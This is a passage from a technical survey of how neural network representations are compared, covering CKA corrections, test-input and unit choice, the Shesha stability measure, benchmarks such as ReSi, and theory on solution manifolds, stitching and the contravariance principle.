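In a demonstration on 20 images, two ResNets with heavily randomised weights had a first-layer CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

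A larger test measured how often an ImageNet network and a CIFAR-10 network scored as significantly more similar than random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the share of pairs that passed rose from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the last four blocks, no pair passed under any measure. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks' later layers really are dissimilar because the two datasets contain such different classes.

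The correction made the most difference when comparing scores from different datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in the same language. They expected less similarity between the models for languages less like English, which had the most training data. With only four languages, the rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after it. For four styles of image, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.75. When they tested whether CKA tracks differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the correlation rose negligibly, from 0.139 to 0.145.

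The correction assumes that the inputs' similarities add linearly to those the network creates, which is less plausible in deep layers. It also removes the structure of the inputs, which may be of interest. If a layer copies its input, as the first network's does when the inputs are the corners of the square, then K = K₀, the subtraction leaves nothing, and the corrected score is undefined. Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA is suitable for comparing networks on a single dataset, and that some neuroscientists have good reason to keep the inputs' structure.

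### The choice of test inputs

Like RSA, CKA depends on the choice of inputs even when both networks are fixed. The table compares the network that copies a point in the plane with the one that triples its horizontal coordinate.

| Test inputs | Linear CKA between the two networks |
|---|---|
| Points on the horizontal axis only | 1 |
| (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1) | 0.78 |
| (1,0), (0,√3), (−1,0), (0,−√3) | 0.60 |

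Along the horizontal axis, the two networks differ only in scale, which CKA ignores. With the last set, the vertical component is larger than the horizontal one in the first network but smaller in the second, so the networks' main directions of variation differ.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured this dependence in 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images and textures. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA between every pair of models. Then, for each pair of datasets, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists of CKA scores. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the scores are higher on one of them.

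When the models were grouped by training objective, training data, architecture and size, the objective had the largest effect on how consistently similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over more reliably than those among models trained to classify images or match images with text. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors. The trend was the same for linear CKA and for CKA with a narrow RBF kernel.

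Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity had stable scores, while scores in the middle of the range varied most between datasets. A moderate CKA score on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence of how similar two models are in general.

The comparison between groups can't fully separate the effect of the objective from the effects of the other three attributes, because the four often go together in real models. A correlation also depends on how much the scores vary within a group. If all the image-text models are about equally similar to one another, small changes could reorder the pairs and lower the correlation even though every score barely changes.

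The scores depended less on the number of images than on their type. For linear CKA, a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate the similarity of two models on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

### The choice of units

Analysts sometimes use only some of a layer's units, for example when they prune a network or train a linear classifier on selected units. Raju's preprint *Geometric Stability* introduces a measure called Shesha to test whether different parts of a layer contain the same geometry:

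1. Divide the layer's units at random into two equal halves.
2. Compute a dissimilarity matrix from each half, using cosine distance.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat this for 30 random divisions and average the results.

A value near 1 means both halves rank the distances between inputs in nearly the same order. A value near 0 means the two rankings have little relation to each other, and a negative value means inputs that are close together in one half tend to be far apart in the other.

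Shesha uses cosine distance, which is undefined for a zero vector, so we first turn the square by 45 degrees. This puts input a at (0.71, 0.71), b at (−0.71, 0.71), c at (−0.71, −0.71) and d at (0.71, −0.71). Each half has one unit. The first unit groups a with d and b with c, while the second groups a with b and c with d. The two lists of distances have a correlation of −0.5.

Suppose a wider layer stores each coordinate in two units. Its four units can be divided into halves in three ways. In two of them, each half has both coordinates and the correlation is 1, while in the third, each half has both copies of one coordinate and the correlation is −0.5. Shesha is therefore 0.5 for the wider layer, even though its linear CKA with the original square is 1.

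A rotation can have a similar effect without adding units. When Raju rotated a stable representation to align its axes with its principal components, Shesha fell from 0.903 to almost 0, while CKA with the original stayed at 1. Each unit then held a different component, so the halves no longer duplicated each other.

Shesha depends on the coordinates by design, because selecting units only makes sense in a particular set of coordinates. Permuting the units or flipping their signs doesn't change the score. But rotating a residual stream with absorbed gains or rescaling individual units of a ReLU layer can change it, even if the network's output stays the same.

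### How Shesha relates to CKA

*Geometric Stability* compares CKA and Shesha in 2,463 configurations of models and data from seven fields, including vision, language, proteins and recordings of neurons. In the controlled tests, CKA compares a transformed representation with the original, while Shesha compares halves of the transformed representation with each other.

| Type of configuration | Number | Correlation between CKA and Shesha |
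|---|---|---|
| Random projections, selected units, added noise | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Unmodified models | 237 | +0.33 |
| Keeping only the top principal components, as new coordinates | 948 | −0.47 |

The negative correlation arises because keeping more components brings the representation closer to the original but gives the two halves more unrelated directions. With 300 components of a vision representation, CKA was 0.972, while Shesha had fallen from 0.73 to −0.14.

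Removing the largest component has the opposite effect. In synthetic data whose component variances fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, removing it reduced CKA with the original to 0.27 but Shesha only from 0.98 to 0.95. The remaining components, which held about 39% of the variance, were unchanged.

Raju then measured Shesha in 170 pretrained vision models on six datasets. DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models, was in the lowest quarter for stability on five of the datasets, although its representations were among the best for classifying new kinds of images. On satellite photographs, it was among the most stable. Its successor, DINOv3, had a higher average Shesha, 0.72 compared with 0.49, but the two generations differ in too many ways to identify the cause. On CIFAR-10, DINOv2 had the lowest Shesha of all 36 families but the highest participation ratio, so its low stability did not come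 from using few dimensions.

To test whether Shesha matters in practice, Raju trained linear classifiers on 100 random halves of each model's units and measured how much their accuracy varied. The raw correlation between Shesha and this variation ranged from −0.69 to +0.38 across datasets. After controlling for how well the whole representation suited the task, higher Shesha was associated with less variation on five of the six datasets, but suitability for the task predicted variation more consistently. Shesha showed no consistent relationship with robustness to corrupted images.

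### Shesha and the noise ceiling

Shesha resembles the noise ceiling that neuroscientists use with RSA, but the two measure different kinds of reliability. A noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation any model could reach with noisy brain data. In the usual version, which Nili and colleagues introduced in 2014, the analyst correlates each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average over everyone to get an upper estimate, then leaves that person out of the average to get a lower one. If the two estimates are 0.5 and 0.4, a model that scores 0.45 fits the data about as well as the noise and the differences between people allow.

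A noise ceiling compares matrices from different people or repeated measurements, each computed from all the recorded units, whereas Shesha compares matrices computed from different units in a single set of measurements. If an artificial network gives the same activations every time, repeated measurements agree perfectly, but its Shesha score can still be close to 0. A low Shesha score also doesn't limit how similar a representation can be to another model's. Raju's rotated representation had a Shesha score near 0 but a CKA of 1 with the original.

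## Testing similarity measures against known answers

A similarity score can be far above chance and stable across samples, yet not track any difference the analyst cares about. This is hard to check because pairs of networks have no known true similarity. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that without an outside criterion for a good score, researchers can only test a measure against controls within the comparison itself.

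*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build such controls. In *grounding by prediction*, researchers measure how much the networks' predictions differ and require similarity scores to fall as the difference grows. In *grounding by design*, they create groups of representations that ought to differ from each other, and require representations to be more similar within a group than between groups. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues uses grounding by design, because each group contains the same layer from ten copies of a network.

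The two approaches can favour different measures. In the four-point example, both networks have the same outputs, so under grounding by prediction a measure should give them the highest possible score, 1. CCA does, but linear CKA gives 0.78. If a researcher had stretched the axis on purpose and wanted to detect the stretch, however, only CKA would succeed.

### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) made the first systematic attempt to test similarity measures against how networks function. They called a measure sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to other changes.

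One test of specificity used five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. Each layer was expected to be close to the same layer in the other model. But according to projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), layer 7 was farther from its counterpart than from any other layer in its own network. According to CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was less specific than CKA and only distinguished layers that were four or five apart.

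To test sensitivity, researchers deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detected when the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between models trained with different random seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

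| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA comes last because the largest components dominate it.

### Correlating distance with function

Both tests assume that differences between random seeds are unimportant, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement:

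1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or random seed.
2. Measure the accuracy associated with each one, and take the most accurate as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The reference is the most accurate representation because two weak models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. The table gives the Spearman correlations. PWCCA has no results for images because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

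| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
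| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was the best or close to the best in every row, while CKA and PWCCA each fell behind in some. Ding and colleagues conclude that Procrustes, which earlier work had often overlooked, is a good compromise between the two.

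The correlations differ more between rows than between measures. For BERT, they were high when the representations came from different layers or had lost most of their components, since these changes have large effects on accuracy. They were low in most tests that varied only the seed. The exception was the test with misleading sentence pairs, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across seeds. The distances in that test came from representations of ordinary sentences, so they contained some information about how the models would handle unusual ones.

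Probe accuracy measures what a linear classifier can decode from a layer, not what the network outputs. Only the tests on corrupted images and on misleading, antonym and number sentences used the networks' own predictions.

### The six tests of ReSi

The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, covers many more measures and models. It tests 24 measures on 14 architectures: four graph networks (which classify the nodes of a graph, such as a citation network), three language models and seven image classifiers. It uses three graph datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets. The measures include almost all those described above, with several variants of Procrustes distance and some that compare a single descriptive statistic of each representation.

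| Test | Networks compared | What a measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten copies with different seeds | Give lower similarity when accuracies are farther apart |
| Output difference | The same ten copies | Give lower similarity when predictions differ more |
| Label randomisation | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Give higher similarity within groups than between them |
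| Shortcuts | Groups trained on inputs with an added hint that reveals the label with differing reliability | The same |
| Augmentation | Groups trained with different amounts of altered data | The same |
| Layer monotonicity | Layers of one network | Give lower similarity to layers farther apart |

The accuracy and output tests use grounding by prediction. Ten copies form 45 pairs. The score is the Spearman correlation across these pairs, with the sign set so that higher is better.

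Klabunde and colleagues measure the difference between two networks' outputs in two ways. One is the share of inputs on which the networks predict different classes. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical. Both can reveal differences between equally accurate networks. For example, if two networks each misclassify a different one of four inputs, both are 75% accurate, but they disagree on half of the inputs.

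In the label, shortcut and augmentation tests, each group contains five networks. The two scores are the conformity rate and the area under the precision-recall curve. The conformity rate is the share of comparisons in which a pair from the same group is more similar than a pair from different groups. To compute the area, the analyst ranks all pairs by similarity and moves a cutoff down the list. Precision is the share of pairs above the cutoff that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs that lie above it. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall.

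An area of 1 means that every same-group pair ranks above every other pair. A random ranking scores roughly the share of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five and 0.17 for five groups of five. A score of 0.44 is therefore about what chance gives with two groups, but well above chance with five.

For layer monotonicity, the conformity rate measures how often two layers are at least as similar to each other as any two layers that enclose them. For example, layers 2 and 3 should be at least as similar as layers 1 and 4. A second score is the Spearman correlation between similarity and the distance between layers.

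### No measure wins throughout

When Klabunde and colleagues combined the rankings from all tests, CKA came first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap did best on vision, although few researchers use it there. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

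The next table gives the correlations in the two prediction tests for one graph network (GraphSAGE on Flickr), one language model (BERT on film reviews) and one image classifier (ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes). Output difference is the JSD.

| Measure | Accuracy, graph | Accuracy, language | Accuracy, vision | Output, graph | Output, language | Output, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
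| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| GULP | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |

CKA, Procrustes, RSA and Jaccard all track differences in the graph and language models' outputs better than differences in their accuracy. One reason may be that ReSi compares all pairs of networks, while Ding and colleagues compared each representation only with the most accurate one.

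The correlations are also uncertain. Klabunde and colleagues mark a correlation of about 0.3 as significant at the 5% level, which is roughly the threshold for 45 independent pairs. But these pairs come from only ten networks, so one unusual network affects nine pairs. The true threshold is probably higher, and small differences between measures in the table mean little.

In tests whose answers are known by design, a measure can score perfectly on one test and poorly on another. On GraphSAGE, GULP scored 1.00 on the layer-order test but 0.43 on the shortcut test, where CKA, RSA and Procrustes all scored 1.00. On BERT, the best score for any measure on the shortcut test was 0.64.

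Preprocessing also has a large effect. ReSi includes a version of Procrustes distance that does not divide each representation by its norm. Omitting this normalisation lowered the correlation with output difference from 0.63 to −0.18 for GraphSAGE, but raised the label randomisation score from 0.49 to 0.86 for BERT. The BERT groups therefore seem to differ in the overall size of their activations, a difference that normalisation removes.

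Later work has reached similar conclusions. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) evaluates new measures with both ReSi and the tests of Ding and colleagues, and describes performance as "very task-dependent". *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several measures into one, which recovered known groupings of vision models and brain regions better than any measure alone.

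### What can be decoded and what the network uses

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose the readout in the four-point example used only the horizontal coordinate of the square. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero would then leave every output unchanged, but a probe could no longer distinguish b from d, and linear CKA with the original would fall from 1 to 0.71.

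Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested how well similarity measures track changes in a network's performance and in what a linear decoder can recover. They produced these changes by ablating groups of units, which means removing the units' contribution. Every measure they tested was more sensitive to changes in what was decodable than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for tracking performance.

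Tests that use probes as the ground truth, including several by Ding and colleagues, may overstate how closely similarity measures relate to a network's behaviour.

### Agreement with behaviour across different models

The models in ReSi's prediction tests differ only in their random seed. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) instead compares 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and some untrained networks, using 20 image datasets that include silhouettes, sketches, faces and flowers.

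For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations, mostly from the last layer before the output. They compared the readouts' class probabilities, their patterns of confusion between classes, and which images each readout classified correctly. This gave a table of behavioural similarity between every pair of models. They then correlated this table with the one from each similarity measure.

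| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (regression) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

These correlations are much higher than ReSi's for ResNet18, where Procrustes scored 0.24 and CKA 0.30. A likely reason is that the untrained networks differ greatly from the trained ones in both geometry and behaviour. A measure that could not rank the trained models at all would still get a substantial correlation by separating them from the untrained ones.

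Bo and colleagues used d′ to quantify how well each similarity measure separates trained from untrained models. They took the average similarity between two trained models, subtracted the average similarity between a trained and an untrained model, and divided the result by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes had an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Of the measures tested, the three that agreed best with behaviour also best separated trained from untrained models. The study therefore supports using those three for coarse distinctions, but Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer ones.

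Behavioural measures barely separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of at most 0.61. Soft matching, which pairs individual units but lets a unit have several partners, separated them best among the representational measures, with a d′ of 1.61. This is a strength if the analyst wants to detect differences in architecture rather than in behaviour.

CCA may have scored low partly because there were too few images. Most of the datasets had between 160 and 1,500, while the layers before the output in AlexNet and VGG16, two of the models, have 4,096 units. With fewer images than units, the analyst has to reduce the number of dimensions before using CCA.

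Bo and colleagues also note that their results depend on the readout. A readout that used only a few units might favour measures that compare individual units.

### Whether passing a test makes a measure valid

Grounding by prediction is well justified in only one direction. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs can have different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this analytically for deep linear networks. A measure should therefore be penalised for a high score when outputs differ, but not necessarily for a low score when they agree. A correlation penalises both, so it would count CKA's 0.78 for the four-point example as an error,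 even though the two geometries are different.

A measure can also pass a test grounded by design without comparing how the two networks arrange the inputs. On label randomisation, IMD (the heat-trace measure) scored 1.00 for ResNet18, and the difference in concentricity (a single number computed separately for each network) scored 0.96 for BERT. Both scores would stay the same if an analyst shuffled the order of the inputs in one network. These measures can detect that two networks were trained differently, but not whether the networks treat the same inputs as alike.

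The designed groups may not differ in the expected way either. Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' validation performance to confirm that training had the intended effect, but they acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns. The assumption behind layer monotonicity can also fail. If one layer stretches the square and the next undoes the stretch, the first and third representations are identical and the middle one is different, so a measure that correctly detects this would violate layer monotonicity.

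ReSi's scores use only the order of the similarities. Procrustes distance and its angular version always rise together, so their results are identical in every test. Like the layer-matching test, the benchmark can't show whether a particular similarity is high, or whether a difference of 0.1 between two pairs matters.

Except in the layer test, ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, which is the closest to the output and so the most likely to track it. All the models in ReSi are classifiers. SmolLM2, the largest language model, was fine-tuned to classify sentences or pairs of sentences, and all copies of it started from the same pretrained weights. CKA's first place on language is therefore weak evidence about the middle layers of models that generate text, or about models from different developers.

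*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) reports that standard similarity measures missed a difference deliberately trained into networks. They trained the networks on handwritten digits with an extra objective that changed how units were organised into groups with similar responses. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, but the networks differed in their robustness to unfamiliar images and in which parts of the input affected their predictions. Some of this insensitivity is by design, because a rotation can change which units respond alike while preserving every distance between inputs. An analyst checking whether two networks use the same circuits would count the result as a failure, but one checking whether they treat the same inputs as alike might not.

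## What geometry can and cannot imply about function

Benchmarks measure how closely similarity scores track behaviour in particular collections of networks. They can't show whether a network's function determines its geometry, or the reverse. Braun and colleagues answer both questions for two-layer linear networks, for which they derived a formula describing every set of weights that solves a task as well as possible.

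### The family of optimal networks

Let the rows of X₀ be the inputs to a two-layer linear network. The first layer produces the hidden representation X = X₀W₁, and the readout produces the output XW₂. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₁W₂, so the readout can undo any invertible map applied to the hidden layer. Varying that map gradually produces a continuous family of networks with the same output. The *solution manifold* is the complete set of optimal weights.

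Some networks on the manifold aren't related by any such change of coordinates, because a hidden layer can hold information that the task doesn't require. Suppose the task in the four-point example is to output only the horizontal coordinate, x₁. One network stores x₁ in a single unit. Another also stores 3x₂ in a second unit that its readout doesn't use. Both solve the task perfectly, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.11.

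A network can even mix x₂ into a unit that the readout uses, as long as the readout can cancel it using another unit. For example, if the units hold x₁ + x₂ and x₂, subtracting the second from the first gives the right output, x₁. If the inputs had a third coordinate that was always 0 in the training data, its weights could take any value without affecting the training error.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of optimal solution by what else the weights minimise.

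| Solution type | Quantity it minimises, among optimal networks | Do the training data determine the Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₁W₂‖² | no |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

A representation is called *task-specific* if the training data fully determine its Gram matrix, and *task-agnostic* if the Gram matrix also depends on which optimal weights the network has. General and least-squares solutions allow almost any Gram matrix from which a linear readout can still recover the target.

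To demonstrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, such as a pea, and a hierarchy of categories, such as plants and animals. The network received a random vector for each item and had to output that item's categories. They found an optimal network whose hidden layer arranged the items in the shape of an elephant. In the solution with minimum representation norm, items that were closer in the hierarchy had more similar representations.

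### Why minimising the norm fixes the geometry

Stretching one direction of the hidden layer by a factor s multiplies that direction's share of ‖X‖² by s². To keep the output the same, the readout weights for that direction must shrink by the same factor, which divides their share of ‖W₂‖² by s². The sum of the two shares is lowest at only one value of s. Rotations change neither norm, so they are the only freedom left, and they don't affect the Gram matrix. Irrelevant information adds to ‖X‖² without improving the output, so the minimum excludes it.

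For the minimum representation norm, the formula that Braun and colleagues derive has a simple form. If Y is the table of optimal outputs, with one row per input, the hidden layer's Gram matrix is

XXᵀ = (YYᵀ)^(1/2),

the matrix square root of the outputs' own Gram matrix. Two networks of this type with the same outputs therefore have the same geometry.

When the weight norm is minimized, the Gram matrix also depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs are the corners of the stretched copy, and the task is to output them unchanged. The network with minimum weight norm keeps the horizontal axis 3 times as long as the vertical one, while the network with minimum representation norm makes it √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long. The CKA between their representations is 0.98, so two task-specific networks with the same function can have slightly different geometry.

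### Which pressures select a fixed geometry

Braun and colleagues then asked why a network would end up with a task-specific representation. One answer is that it makes the network more robust to random noise in the weights. Noise in a readout weight has a larger effect if the hidden activations are large, and noise in a first-layer weight has a larger effect if the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected increase in error is proportional to ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖², plus a constant. Only networks with minimum representation norm minimise this increase.

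Noise in the inputs, by contrast, passes through the whole network, so the expected error increases in proportion to ‖W₁W₂‖², whatever the hidden layer looks like. The table compares how much each kind of noise increases the error in the four-point example when the task is to output the input unchanged.

| Hidden layer | ‖X‖² | ‖W₂‖² | Parameter-noise cost, ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Input-noise cost, ‖W₁W₂‖² |
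|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched copy | 20 | 1.11 | 21.1 | 2 |
| Square | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Square at 0.84 times the size | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2 |

Parameter noise strongly favours the square over the stretched copy, and the minimum is again a square. Changing the relative amounts of noise in the two layers would change the size of this square but not its shape. Input noise doesn't favour any of the three. Among all optimal networks, it selects the least-squares solutions, which don't respond to input directions that never varied in training. The hidden geometry of these solutions is still almost arbitrary.

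Generalisation doesn't determine the geometry either. Braun and colleagues worked out which of the optimal networks do best on a second dataset. That dataset constrains only how the whole network maps the input directions that the first dataset left unobserved. The hidden layer can vary as much as before, so good performance on new data is not in itself a reason to expect two networks to share a geometry.

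Training may still favour task-specific solutions. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, pushes a network towards the minimum weight norm, and gradient descent can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. The theory covers every optimal network regardless of how it was trained, so it doesn't show how often training produces task-agnostic ones.

### Comparing networks that drift through the family

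Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks on the solution manifold, using small networks with 16 hidden units trained on four examples. The RSA correlation between two networks stayed constant when both were task-specific, but fluctuated unpredictably when either was task-agnostic, even if the two computed the same function.

Regression was misleading in a different way. Whether one hidden layer could predict another depended mainly on the types of solution the networks used and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic layers predicted others well because they also contained information irrelevant to the task. Task-specific layers lacked that information, so they predicted task-agnostic layers poorly.

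A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of a walk quickly became inaccurate, although the network's own output stayed optimal. Neuroscientists have observed that the activity associated with a stable behaviour can change over time, which they call representational drift. According to Braun and colleagues, such drift need not mean that the function has changed.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

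There is no complete formula for the solution manifold of a nonlinear network, so Braun and colleagues constructed examples. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The adjustment kept the predicted class the same for every image in the training set, but didn't constrain the network's raw output scores or its predictions on new images.

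In a stricter experiment, Braun and colleagues took networks trained from eight random starting points, applied four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, and measured how noise affected the test error.

| Change to the network | More sensitive to input noise? | More sensitive to parameter noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up units' incoming weights and scale down their outgoing weights | no | yes |
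| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | no | yes |
| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | no | yes, but less so |
| Add weights in input directions that never vary in the data | yes | no |

With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. This matches the linear theory, because the changes that alter the hidden geometry don't affect accuracy but make the network less robust to errors in its weights. Duplication does less harm because independent errors in the copies partly cancel. These experiments show that a nonlinear network's hidden geometry can change without reducing accuracy, but the researchers introduced the changes deliberately.

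### What a new readout could recover

Similarity measures relate more directly to what an analyst could decode from a representation with a new readout. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed that CKA and CCA measure the average agreement between optimal linear readouts across many decoding tasks.

GULP's prediction matrices, P₁ and P₂, make the connection between geometry and function explicit. If z is a list of independent random targets, one per input, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then ridge regression predicts P₁z from one network and P₂z from the other. The inner product of these predictions, averaged over z, is tr(P₁P₂). Dividing by ‖P₁‖‖P₂‖ gives a score of 1 if the predictions always agree up to a constant factor.

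With no penalty on the readout's weights, the score is the average squared canonical correlation if both layers have the same rank. With a very large penalty, P₁ and P₂ become nearly proportional to the centred Gram matrices, and the score becomes linear CKA. For the square and the stretched copy, with both scaled to an average squared length of 1, the scores are:

| Ridge penalty λ | Average agreement |
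|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| very large (linear CKA) | 0.78 |

CKA is lower than CCA here because heavily penalised readouts largely ignore the vertical axis of the stretched copy.

The score is an average over random targets, so it guarantees little about any particular target. For example, removing the vertical axis from the stretched copy leaves a CKA of 0.99 with the original, but no readout can then distinguish b from d. The guarantee covers every target only when the score is exactly 1, in which case the two representations differ by at most a rotation, a shift and a uniform scaling.

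### From reconstructing the input to every other task

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that covers every task rather than an average over tasks. They call two representations functionally similar for a target if neither contains information about the target that the other lacks. This definition compares what can be decoded from the representations, not what the networks output. They call the two representationally similar if the same condition holds when the target is the original input.

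Their theorem states that if two representations are similar for reconstructing the input, they are similar for every task derived from the input. If the second representation adds nothing to what the first reveals about the input, it also adds nothing about any quantity computed from the input. The same argument applies to any detailed task and a coarser version of it, such as naming a dog's breed and recognising that it is a dog. The reverse is false, since a layer that stores only x₁ is equivalent to the square for decoding the horizontal coordinate but not the vertical one.

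Researchers can test for this kind of similarity by *stitching*, which means training a small map that feeds one network's activations into the remaining layers of another. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations are functionally similar, in their sense, exactly when stitching works perfectly in both directions, if the stitching maps are unrestricted and the remaining layers make the best possible predictions. Both directions are needed because a map can turn the square into x₁ alone but can't restore x₂ afterwards. In practice, they divide the stitched accuracy by the receiving network's original accuracy in each direction and take the lower result.

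The theorem doesn't involve geometry. Four distinct points contain the same information in any arrangement, because an unrestricted decoder could memorise which point is which. Geometry matters once the analyst limits the decoder. In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced *usable information*, which measures how much a representation lowers the best prediction loss that a chosen family of decoders can achieve.

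Suppose the target is whether an input belongs to the pair a and c or to the pair b and d. No straight line separates the two pairs in the square, and a linear classifier can do no better than assign each pair a probability of 50%. The square therefore has 0 bits of linearly usable information about the target. If we add a third unit that is on for a and c and off for b and d, a linear classifier can separate the pairs perfectly, and the layer has 1 bit.

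A linear readout can also reconstruct the original coordinates perfectly from both layers, so linear similarity for reconstruction doesn't imply linear similarity for every derived task. With limited decoders, the implication holds only if the decoders allowed for the derived task can reconstruct the input and then compute the target from it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require the decoder families to be coherent.

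### When a hard task forces units to match

Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed the *contravariance principle*, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so the solutions should be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this into theorems about networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map and a shift relate two layers, from strong alignment, in which individual units match except for their order and, for ReLU, their scale.

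Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, as long as the task uses every unit in that earlier layer. For ReLU, a task uses a unit if the unit is on for some of the task's inputs and off for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

The proof for ReLU relies on the kink where a unit switches on. Suppose the units in one network compute the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point, and the units in another compute the same coordinates after a 45-degree rotation. Before the ReLU, a linear map relates the two layers exactly. After the ReLU, the next layer's response bends along the horizontal and vertical axes in the first network and along the diagonals in the second. A linear map can't move these bends, so it can't relate the two networks at the next layer. A linear network has no kinks, which is why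 the solution manifold of Braun and colleagues allows rotations.

If the task uses only some of the units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least m/d of them, where d is the layer's width and m is the fewest units the architecture can use and still reach the required loss. The guarantee is strong if a task needs 800 of 1,000 units and weak if it needs 50. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d is often moderate or high in trained networks but have not measured it.

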